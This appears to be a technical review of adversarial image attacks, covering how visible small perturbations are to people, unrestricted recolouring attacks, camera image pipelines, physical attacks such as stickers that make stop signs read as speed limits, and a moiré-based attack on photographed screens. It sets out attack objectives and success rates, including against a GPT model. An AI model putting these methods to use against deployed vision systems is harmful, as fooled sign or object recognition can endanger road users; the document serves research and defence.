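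| Study | Images | Task | Budget in levels | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Ten birds, each in one clean and four altered versions | Say whether each image is perturbed | 8 | Over 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 altered, 25 clean | Say whether each image is perturbed | 8 | 27.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 altered, 25 clean | Say whether each image is perturbed | 16 | 42% |
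| Zhao and colleagues | 40 altered, from four attacks | Pick the 20 most perturbed | 16 | 30% to 84%, depending on the attack |

The bird survey made the noise easier to recognize. Before it began, Redgrave and Czajka showed every participant a clean image and one with noise at 8/255, so they knew what noise of that strength looked like. The 50 pictures also included a clean version of every bird, which participants could remember and compare with the altered ones. The task was therefore somewhere between comparing two images and judging one alone.

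People's willingness to answer "perturbed" also matters. In the bird survey, four out of five pictures were altered, and someone who flags many pictures early on may keep flagging them. This habit could have raised the 80%, but it can't explain the whole result, because the same people missed nearly all the faintest changes.

Zhao and colleagues' participants were very cautious, wrongly flagging only 2% of the clean images in the test at 16 and 6.9% in the test at 8. In the standard model of detection tasks, viewers flag an image when their impression of noise passes a threshold they set themselves. If they lower the threshold, they catch more altered images but also wrongly flag more clean ones, even though their eyesight hasn't changed.

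If impressions of clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, the model allows a rough conversion between flagging rates at different levels of caution. Flagging 42% of altered images and 2% of clean ones takes the same ability as flagging about 82% and 18%. At a budget of 8, the measured 27.4% and 6.9% correspond to about 67% and 33%. The 42% therefore doesn't mean that the changes to the other 58% of altered images were invisible. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from differences in how cautious people were.

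The type of image probably contributes too. Photographs of birds often have smooth backgrounds such as sky or water, where noise shows more, while Zhao and colleagues attacked general photographs from a 2017 competition. Neither study varied the type of image while holding everything else constant, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The comparison of four attacks gives better evidence about the pattern of the noise, because the same people judged images with the same cap. Its percentages are only relative, though. Zhao and colleagues told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed, when all of them were. Since everyone had to pick 20 of the 40, the four rates had to average 50%. M-Attack's 30% means that its images looked less altered than those of the other attacks. Participants would have picked the same images more often if the other attacks had been fainter.

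The attacks also differ in how much of the budget they use. On average, M-Attack changed each value in a picture by about 8 levels, M-Attack-V2 by 10, AnyAttack by 14 and SSA-CWA by 15. This explains why people picked AnyAttack and SSA-CWA more often than the other two, but not why they picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, which made slightly larger changes. The remaining difference must come from the pattern of the noise or where it falls.

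A smaller budget makes an attack harder to see but also less effective. In one series of tests against GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 68% of the time with a budget of 16, 44% with 8 and 13% with 4. The best budget for an attacker who wants both success and secrecy depends on who will look at the image. Both studies asked people to search for noise, and someone scrolling past the same picture would presumably notice less.

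### Changes within the budget that alter the label

People can usually still recognize a picture when the changes to it are much larger than the smallest they can see. Whether people still give the picture the same label is therefore the easiest of the five tests to pass, but even a small noise budget sometimes allows changes that fail it.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines why networks still do so badly on attacked CIFAR-10 thumbnails. The best networks label nearly all the clean pictures correctly, but the paper's best network, which set a record at the time, labeled only 74% correctly when AutoAttack altered the pictures by up to 8 levels.

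Researchers trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated that accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90%, however much computing power anyone used. They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. They say this is because about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. In one, a horse had changed so much that people no longer agreed it was a horse.

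A benchmark that keeps the old label then counts a sensible answer as a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues' network got 26% of the attacked pictures wrong. If the 10% with unsuitable labels all fall within that group, more than a third of the network's apparent mistakes are on pictures that people would also label differently. The attack success rate would then be too high by the same amount, since pictures that people would relabel don't count as adversarial.

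The 90% figure is an estimate from a small group of people. The extrapolation for networks gives it some support by reaching a similar limit, but it extends far beyond any network that was trained. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that a few altered patches can change what an animal appears to be.

Whether an attack fools people also depends on the network it targets. The better a network resists meaningless noise, the more an attacker has to change what the picture seems to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that small changes to full-sized photographs can fool people, and do so more easily when the attacked network was trained to resist attacks. In an earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), images crafted against ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when viewers had limited time.

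Equal distances don't guarantee the same label either. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 thumbnails in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. According to Sen and colleagues, the result was that people may put two altered versions of a thumbnail into different classes even though both lie at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. The norms are therefore poor guides to the label, but the experiment can't show when a change becomes visible, because people notice changes in a normal-sized picture well before they would rename the object.

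A model can also go wrong by keeping its answer when a picture changes in a way that matters to people. Researchers call the changed pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker erases the top bar of a handwritten 7, so that people read it as a 1. If the bar covers 20 pixels of solid ink and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between the two pictures is √20, or just under 4.5. A model that gives the same label to everything within 4.5 of the original must still answer 7. A robustness test would count that answer as correct, although a person would call it wrong.

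### Dropping the budget

If a budget excludes changes that people don't mind, an attacker might do better without one. An unrestricted attack doesn't limit the pixel norm of its changes. It may recolour a wall, which can plausibly be almost any colour, while leaving skin and sky unchanged. This can shift thousands of values by dozens of levels, and the image can still, in principle, look like an ordinary photograph.

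Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) developed attacks of this kind, which recolour parts of a picture or alter the texture of objects. They and several other groups used human raters to support their claims. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this work and found that none of the human tests gave statistically significant evidence. Many other papers used only automated measures of image quality, or didn't assess quality at all.

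Fazlija and colleagues therefore built a stricter test. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial image keeps three requirements apart. People must still give the picture its original label, the model must give it a different one, and the picture must look as real as unaltered ones. For the last requirement, raters score images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). If *R* is the score, the attack must satisfy

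$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta,$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average, *x′* for altered images and *x* for real images from the same source. The tolerance Δ was 0.2, which they based on how much the average score of real images varied between simulated samples of participants. Raters didn't compare an image with its own reference, so this tests whether altered images look normal on their own.

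Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the gap between real and altered images is smaller than the tolerance. An ordinary significance test would be too easy to pass, because it is designed to detect a difference between two averages, and a small study can miss a difference that exists.

The study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could tell edited pictures from unedited ones. Each then scored 50 real images and 50 images altered by one attack, with hidden attention checks. The results come from 346 people.

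| Attack | How it changes the image | Average score, altered | Average score, real | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours objects from a list of realistic colours | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
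| AdvPP | Diffusion model | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |

All six attacks failed. They had no noise budget to limit them, but their images still didn't look real. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the tolerance. Raters placed images from cAdv, the recolouring method of Bhattad and colleagues, close to "definitely modified".

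The attacks that fooled the model most often weren't the ones that fooled people. NCF fooled the model on 92% of the images and had the widest gap, while AdvPP fooled it on only 8% and had the narrowest. AdvPP also made raters less sure of the real images, whose average score fell from about 1 to 0.59. Raters took longer over each decision in the AdvPP experiment, which suggests they found its images harder to judge.

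One objection is that the test was unusually hard on the attacker. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels, which may force an attack to use stronger colours. They accept that this may be why the cAdv and NCF images looked more altered than the samples in the original papers. Those papers may also have printed their best examples. The result therefore doesn't prove that these methods always produce visible changes, but it shows that the claims made for them need a proper test with people.

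Automated measures can't replace that test yet. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures of image quality into one ranking, and NCF came first, although people found it the easiest to spot. They also checked 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original. The best of these rarely correlated above 0.3 with human scores. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave a negative score to 95% of the NCF images but only 29% of the AdvPP images.

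The failure also leaves open whether anyone would suspect an attack. Participants had read about common ways of editing images and were looking for signs of them. But people see filtered and recoloured photographs every day and seldom wonder why somebody changed them. To measure suspicion, researchers would have to show viewers a recoloured stop sign in a normal setting, without a warning, and ask them afterwards what they thought of it.

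The participants in the studies by Sen and colleagues, Redgrave and Czajka, and Zhao and colleagues also knew they were looking for changes. In all these experiments, participants looked at finished images on a screen, so their answers can't show what a person standing beside the sign would have seen while a camera was recording it.

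## How a camera forms an image, and what that does to a budget

A person and a camera facing the same stop sign receive almost the same light, but they turn it into a picture differently. An attacker who works through the camera depends on those differences, because they determine which changes reach the model and which ones passers-by can see.

### From the scene to the pixels

The lens focuses light from the sign onto the sensor, a chip with a regular grid of light-sensitive sites. Each site gives one reading, so any detail smaller than a site blends into that reading. The eye sees the finest detail at the centre of gaze, where someone with normal sight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across. A camera that spreads 1,920 columns of pixels over a 60-degree view has only 32 columns per degree, so a passer-by who looks straight at the sign may see marks that the camera blurs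 away. The camera's regular grid can also produce coarse bands that aren't in the scene, such as the moiré patterns in photographs of screens.

A site measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so manufacturers put a colour filter over each one, usually two green, one red and one blue in every group of four. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, but they respond to wavelengths differently from the filters. A camera can therefore record different values for two paints that look identical to a person, or similar values for two that look different. Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Most colour cameras have a filter to block it, though some of this light may still get through.

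During the exposure, light frees electrons at each site, and the camera measures the total. Each site can hold only so many electrons, a limit called its full well, and anything brighter comes out as plain white. Photographers measure exposure in stops, and one more stop doubles the light. The eye responds continuously, adjusts gradually to bright or dim surroundings, and sees very fast flicker as steady light. A short exposure, however, can catch a flickering lamp in its dark phase.

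Unlike the eye, many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row, so the top of the picture records a slightly different moment from the bottom.

The readings form the raw image, with one colour per site. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes how the image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a finished picture, typically a JPEG file. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each site from its neighbours, so two thirds of the colour values in a full-size picture are estimates. Denoising smooths out small variations that look like sensor noise, which can include faint adversarial noise. These two stages cause most of the distortion in the baseline camera model of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026).

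The processor also balances the colours for the lighting and applies a tone curve. The simplest curve, gamma correction, takes a reading on a scale from 0 to 1, raises it to the power 1/2.2 and multiplies the result by 255. This gives more of the 256 levels to dark tones, where people notice small differences in light more easily. Many processors also adjust each area according to its surroundings.

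JPEG compression then discards fine detail that a model may rely on, though people are unlikely to notice the loss. Finally, software shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts, such as 224 by 224 pixels, usually by averaging neighbouring values.

Cameras process images in different ways. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* removes noise before demosaicing, while *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) simulates a camera that demosaics first and has more than 70 adjustable parameters. Phones may also align and merge a burst of exposures (*Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021), so a finished picture may not show any single moment.

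### The missing reference image

All these stages together make up the capture process *C*. If *s* is the scene, the model's input is

$$x = C(s).$$

*C* depends on the camera's design, settings and position, and partly on chance, so two photographs of the same scene give different values of *x*.

An attacker with file access changes *x* directly, so anyone who has both the original and the altered file can calculate the distance between them. An attacker with scene access changes *s* to *s′*, and the model receives *C*(*s′*). The change in the pixels is the difference between *C*(*s′*) and *C*(*s*), the photograph the camera would have taken at the same moment and from the same place if the sign had no stickers on it. Nobody can calculate that difference, because *C*(*s*) was never taken.

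A researcher can use a substitute, such as a photograph taken before the stickers went on, but it will have different noise and may have different daylight. Averaging several such photographs removes most of the noise but not the change in daylight. If the camera is in a moving car, the viewpoint will differ too. Each substitute gives a different distance for the same attack, and a budget of 8 doesn't specify which one to use.

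It also doesn't specify where to measure. The researcher could measure in the scene, by how much the stickers change the light that the sign reflects. This is close to what a passer-by responds to, but the unit isn't pixel levels. The researcher could instead compare the raw images or the finished pictures, which can give different results. Suppose a change in the scene raises a raw reading by 1% of the full range. With gamma correction, raising a dark reading from 2% to 3% raises the finished pixel value by about 9 levels, while raising a bright one from 80% to 81% adds little more than 1. Only the first change exceeds a budget of 8 on the finished picture, although the two are equal in the raw image.

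### Ordinary photographs outside the budget

A photographer who finds a picture slightly dark might increase the exposure by a third of a stop, which multiplies the light by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. With a gamma of 2.2, a mid-grey pixel value of 128 becomes

$$128 \times 2^{1/(3 \times 2.2)} \approx 142.$$

That is a change of about 14 levels, well over a budget of 8 and close to a budget of 16. A camera on automatic exposure can make the same adjustment when a cloud passes.

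Two photographs can also differ by more than 8 levels when the light and the settings stay the same. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a site that collects *N* electrons on average typically varies by √*N* from one exposure to the next. Engineers call this shot noise. Assume a full well of 10,000 electrons and no processing except gamma correction. A pixel value of 128 then corresponds to about 2,195 electrons, which typically vary by 47, or 2.1%. Gamma correction divides that percentage by about 2.2, so the typical variation in the finished pixel is

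$$128 \times \frac{47}{2{,}195} \times \frac{1}{2.2} \approx 1.2 \text{ levels}.$$

Both photographs vary, so the typical difference between them is √2 times the variation in either one, or about 1.8 levels. A difference of more than 8 levels occurs at roughly five sites in a million. In two 12-megapixel photographs of a plain grey wall, that is about 60 sites, and any one of them is enough to put the L∞ distance between the photographs above 8 levels.

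Shrinking the photograph averages most of this noise away. If software crops the photograph to 3,000 by 3,000 pixels and shrinks it to 224 by 224, it averages about 180 readings into each new pixel, and the typical difference falls to about 0.13 levels. Averaging can't remove the exposure change, because that change shifts all the pixels together.

Real cameras can vary much more than this calculation suggests. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) photographed an unchanged laboratory scene at 30-second intervals with three cameras. The largest difference between consecutive pictures was 45 levels in one pair and 96 in another. Shot noise of the assumed strength would almost never reach even 11 levels. A tiny movement at a sharp edge, an automatic adjustment or a noisier sensor could explain differences this large.

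Photographs therefore ordinarily fall outside the budget, and that alone doesn't fool a model. In one batch that Kurakin and colleagues tested, the classifier got 85.3% of the clean files right and 79.8% of the photographs of their prints. Those photographs were almost certainly far outside any usual budget around the files, yet accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. Most differences between photographs don't push the model's scores consistently towards a wrong label.

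### Photographing printed noise

If a camera changes pixel values by more than the budget, noise within the budget might not survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with a destruction rate. They took the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when clean but wrongly after the attack, printed and photographed the altered versions, and calculated the fraction that the classifier then labelled correctly.

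| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, one step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Many short steps | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Many short steps towards the least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Larger changes were mostly more likely to still fool the classifier after being photographed, and the crudest attack, the fast method, remained the most effective. At ε = 16, photographing undid 12.5% of the fast method's successes, but overall accuracy on the altered pictures barely changed because the classifier also got wrong some pictures it had previously labelled correctly.

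Printing only pictures whose digital files already fooled the model with high confidence helped the fast method but hurt the attack with many short steps, raising its destruction rate at ε = 16 from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the high confidence often came from the same delicate pixel combinations that photographing destroys.

They also tested separate kinds of distortion on 1,000 pictures, with ε = 16. Changing the brightness by up to 30 levels, or changing the contrast, destroyed under 5% of the attacks made with the first two methods and under 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks with many steps. So a brightness shift of nearly twice the budget was among the distortions least harmful to the attacks. It changes neighbouring values by the same amount and keeps the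 differences between them, while blur and compression remove those differences.

The attacker had an advantage because the phone pointed almost straight at the page and software used printed markers to straighten and crop each picture. A camera in a car, by contrast, approaches a sign from a distance and sees it from changing angles.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the effect of changing the camera's distance. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. Their budget was 51 levels, more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues printed. They printed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, with three altered versions of each, on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like viewing a real sign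 from a few metres away.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Attacks destroyed at 0.5 m | Attacks destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Many short steps | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS (an optimized search) | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At half a metre, the attack with many short steps cut detection from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference.

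Averaging explains why distance can matter so much. Suppose the noise on the sign consists of stripes one pixel wide, alternately 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker. At three times the distance, each pixel covers three stripes. The average of +8, −8 and +8 is about 2.7, so the stripes fade to a third of their strength. Stripes three times as wide would keep their full 8 levels if they lined up with the pixels.

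However, the results at 1.5 metres are weak evidence. The detector missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, and the 86% in the table seems to be based on only the 28 signs it found. Lu and colleagues also concede that much of their attack targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to recognizing a stop sign.

When they attacked a sign classifier instead, the fast method became more effective with distance, and the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. They attribute this to coarser noise, which remains visible from further away. The result seems to rest on only nine signs, but it suggests that an attack may work best at a particular distance, not necessarily the shortest.

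Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector was rarely wrong, though it mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a majority vote over many frames could protect a car, but left open whether anyone could make an image that was adversarial from most distances and angles.

### Designing for many views at once

A positive answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which makes one altered image work across many simulated views. Let *t* be a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, drawn from a set *T* that the attacker chooses. The attacker looks for the *x′* that maximizes

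$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over transformations, *P* is the model's probability for the wrong label *y*\* that the attacker wants, and *d* is a distance. The number λ determines how heavily a large distance counts against the image.

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient for each transformed view and averages the gradients. A fine pattern that helps in one view and hurts in the next contributes little to the average, so the patterns that remain are the ones that help in most views.

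The formula uses the distance between the transformed images *t*(*x′*) and *t*(*x*). A simulation provides the missing reference image, because software can produce the altered and clean versions from the same angle and in the same light. The method doesn't have a fixed ε, though. It penalizes larger changes more, but a big enough improvement in the attack outweighs the penalty.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs this way, each to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. They tested each altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, shifting, noise, small brightness changes and rotation of up to 22.5 degrees. On average, the classifier output that label 96.4% of the time.

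They then applied the method to the surface colours of 3D-printed objects. For these, *T* included views from all sides, brightness from half to double, and errors in the printer's colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The classifier labelled a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else in 16 and correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else in 31 and correctly in 10. It recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time.

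Tests on two objects and one classifier show that an attack can survive a change of viewpoint, but not how often such attacks would work in general. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change, and they describe some of their altered images as noticeably different from the originals. The method also isn't guaranteed to work under conditions outside *T*.

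Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulated transformations might miss some physical effects, so their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also uses real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. It looks for the change *δ* that minimizes

$$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_i\big[J(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)), y^*)\big].$$

The mask *M* confines the change to certain areas of the sign, which gives the stickers the shape of graffiti. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. In the last term, *T*ᵢ aligns the change with the sign in photograph *x*ᵢ, and *J* measures how far the classifier *f*'s output is from the label *y*\* that the attacker wants. As in expectation over transformation, the objective penalizes the size of the change but sets no fixed limit on it.

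The tests covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. Abstract stickers made the classifier output "speed limit 45" in all 15. Stickers shaped like the words LOVE and HATE did so in 10, and four of the five failures were at the shortest distance. A full-size poster of a stop sign with a subtler change succeeded in all 15 and in every video frame from a moving car, so the most visible change wasn't the most effective. Against a second classifier, the abstract stickers worked in 80% of the laboratory tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

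In these tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With semi-random cropping, the success rate for the attacker's chosen label fell to about 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A detector must find the sign itself. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, with the cooperation of Eykholt's team. Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors across video sequences, though only with large changes. They also produced physical objects that worked.

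### Four levels on paper

For several years, then, the attacks that survived a range of viewing conditions mostly needed changes well above the usual budgets. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* challenged this in 2024 with printed noise of only 4 levels. It writes the model's answer as

$$y = f(d(x + \delta)),$$

where *d* stands for printing the picture, photographing the page and cropping the result. No software can compute a gradient through a printer. The attack gets around this by measuring the model's error on an actual photograph of each intermediate version, then adjusting the file as if *d* had changed nothing. The shortcut works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph as well, and PGD needs only the direction of each change.

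The experiment used six pictures. The classifier labeled five of them correctly before the attack, both as files and as photographs of prints. The table shows how many it labeled correctly after the PGD attack.

| ε | Ordinary attack, as files | Ordinary attack, photographed | Tuned attack, as files | Tuned attack, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
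| 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Printing reduced the effect of the ordinary noise but didn't eliminate it. The tuned noise was harmless or only partly effective in the files but much stronger in the photographs. Someone who tested only the files would have thought the tuned noise was the weaker attack.

This shows that noise within a small budget can survive a camera, but the conditions were narrow. One office printer and one hand-held phone produced all the photographs, and the attacker tuned the noise on the same equipment later used to test it. Nobody varied the distance or angle as Lu and colleagues had. The budget again limits only the file, not the photograph. The paper calls the noise imperceptible at every budget up to 16. That claim needs testing with viewers, since the people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey identified most altered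 pictures on a screen at 4 levels and above.

The same paper reports a result for patches, where the attacker controls only part of the scene. In a driving simulator, adding noise of up to 8 levels to a picture in a street cut a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 43.29% to 4.22%. The test used 20 scenes and no real printer, lens or sensor.

Later work has done little to make capture less of an obstacle. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed counterparts, and the paper concludes that attackers must design patches with real photographs. *AdvScene* (2026) still names viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing and sensor noise as a central challenge for physical attacks. Small noise is more likely to work where the capture process hardly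 varies. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies one possible case, in which a dishonest printer alters ballots before a machine reads them. A scanner holds the distance, angle and light nearly constant, so the attacker has far fewer conditions to prepare for.

### Why physical attacks became easier to see

An attacker who can't control the camera can help a change survive being photographed by making it strong enough to stand out from sensor noise, making its pattern coarse enough to survive blur, compression and distance, or concentrating it in one area, as with a sticker. All three tend to make the change easier for people to see. Eykholt and colleagues describe a physical limit on how imperceptible a change can be, because the camera has to register it.

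Wei and colleagues describe the result as a trilemma in which existing attacks usually trade off effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness to changing conditions. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) says that physical attacks are often less constrained and more conspicuous than attacks on files, for the same reason.

Attackers have therefore looked for other ways to be stealthy. One is to give the change an innocent explanation. Eykholt and colleagues make it look like graffiti, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* imitates natural outdoor damage to signs.

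The other approach uses the differences between the camera and the eye. The limit that Eykholt and colleagues describe applies when both register a change in roughly the same way. But a camera samples the scene on a regular grid, for a short time and with its own sensitivity to colour, and an attacker can also target quirks in its processor. A change that is faint or invisible to someone beside the sign can therefore be large in the photograph, and the attacker does not need to keep the pixel values close to those of any reference image.

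## Moiré patterns in photographs of screens

Photographs of screens often show coarse bands or coloured ripples that aren't visible on the screen itself. These moiré patterns appear when the screen's pixel grid overlaps with the camera's sensor grid. They can change pixel values by far more than the usual noise budgets allow, but most people who have photographed a screen are used to them.

### How two fine grids make a coarse band

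The simplest moiré needs only two sets of parallel lines, one over the other, with slightly different spacing. The lines start in step, drift apart and come back into step, and each full cycle produces one broad band. If the spacings are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the sets have 1/*p*₁ and 1/*p*₂ lines per millimetre, and the bands repeat at the difference between these two frequencies:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \left|\frac{1}{p_1} - \frac{1}{p_2}\right|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{|p_1 - p_2|}.$$

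Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, built such a pair as a way to prove that a video came from a real camera. They laid a sheet of narrow lenses, 0.508 mm apart, over printed lines 0.52 mm apart. The bands repeat every

$$\frac{0.508 \times 0.52}{0.012} \approx 22 \text{ mm},$$

which is about 42 times the spacing of the lines. The overlap magnifies movement as well. If one layer shifts by a tenth of a millimetre relative to the other, the bands move by about 4 mm.

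On a typical screen, each pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue stripe, called subpixels, so the red stripes form a regular grid. The red-filtered sites on a camera's sensor form another grid, usually in every second column. *MoCHA-former* (2025) attributes moiré in recordings of screens mainly to interference between the subpixels and the colour filters.

Suppose the camera is at a distance where 26 red stripes fall across 25 red sites, or 1.04 stripes per site. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the brightness rise and fall smoothly between 0 and 1. Red site number *n* then reads

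$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi \times 1.04\,n) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi \times 0.04\,n),$$

because removing *n* whole cycles doesn't change the cosine. The right-hand side describes a coarse band that repeats every 25 red sites.

| Red site | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Engineers call this aliasing. The readings are identical to those a real band on the screen would produce, so it's impossible to tell from them that the band is false. The ripples are often coloured because the red, green and blue stripes lie side by side and their bands peak in different places.

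In a real camera, each site averages the light across its own width, which weakens the band. If a red site is half as wide as the distance from one red site to the next, averaging reduces the swing to about 61%, and lens blur reduces it further. The remaining swing can still change pixel values by more than a budget of 8. For example, a band that raises and lowers the light by 20% moves a mid-grey pixel value of 128 up to about 139 and down to about 116, assuming a gamma of 2.2.

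Shrinking a photograph removes most random noise but much less of a coarse moiré band. Reducing the width from 3,000 pixel columns to 224 means averaging about 13 columns at a time, so a band that repeats every 50 columns keeps nearly 90% of its strength.

The pattern is also very sensitive to the camera's position. Moving the camera in the example from 50 cm to 49 cm away makes the stripes about 2% larger on the sensor and roughly doubles the width of the bands.

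### Why a person at the screen sees no bands

The eye blurs the stripes together before they can produce moiré. On a monitor with four pixels per millimetre, seen from 60 cm, each stripe is about 1/120 of a degree wide, too fine for normal sight to resolve. Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, attribute the blending to the eye's optics and to nerve cells that combine signals from neighbouring points. The eye's light-sensitive cells are also less regularly spaced than the sites on a camera sensor, so any stripes that weren't blurred would be less likely to form neat bands.

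A person looking at the screen therefore cannot see the change, while someone who opens the photograph later can see the bands but may attribute them to the camera.

### The Moiré Attack

Niu and colleagues first checked whether ordinary moiré could cause a classifier to make mistakes. They showed pictures on four displays, including a television and an outdoor screen, and photographed each display 20 times with each of three cameras, from a range of angles. They then gave the classifier both the photographs and the original files. The paper prints examples of right and wrong answers, which show that mistakes happen, but it doesn't report an error rate. The photographs also don't separate the effect of moiré from the effects of angle and lighting.

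The Moiré Attack itself runs entirely in software. It simulates a photograph of a screen in six stages:

1. Resize the picture to fit the simulated screen.
2. Replace each pixel with a block of nine single-colour subpixels. Each subpixel keeps only one of the pixel's three colour values, so the picture becomes darker.
3. Rotate the picture by a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, and distort it slightly as a lens would.
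4. Sample the result through a grid of colour filters. This stage produces the moiré and leaves a raw image.
5. Add noise to the raw image.
6. Estimate the missing colours (demosaicing) and remove some of the noise.

Earlier simulations used random noise in stage 5. In the Moiré Attack, the attacker calculates the noise instead. Let *g* stand for all six stages, δ for the noise and κ for the other settings, such as the angle. The attacker looks for a δ that satisfies

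$$f\big(g(x, \delta, \kappa)\big) \ne y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where *f* is the classifier and *y* the correct label. (This is the untargeted version.) Niu and colleagues made the simulation differentiable, which means that software can trace the classifier's error back to every raw reading. The attacker then adjusts the noise in small steps, much as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

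### What this epsilon limits

An ordinary attack with ε = 4 keeps every pixel value in the final image within 4 levels of the original, but in the Moiré Attack, ε = 4 limits only the noise from stage 5.

| Images compared | What the distance includes | Limited by ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image with and without the calculated noise | The noise | Yes |
| Finished simulated photograph with and without the noise | The noise after processing | Only indirectly |
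| Original file and finished simulated photograph | Moiré, darkening, rotation, distortion and noise | No |

The simulation demosaics by averaging neighbouring readings. An average of changes no larger than 4 can't be larger than 4, so the noise stays about the same size in the finished picture, apart from any effect of the denoising.

The final image can differ from the original file by far more than ε. Stage 2 leaves red light in only a third of the subpixels, so in a white area the average red value falls from 255 to 85 unless the software brightens the picture. That change of 170 levels is more than 40 times an ε of 4, and rotation adds large changes wherever the picture has edges. Comparing the Moiré Attack with PGD "at the same budget" therefore does not show which attack alters the picture less.

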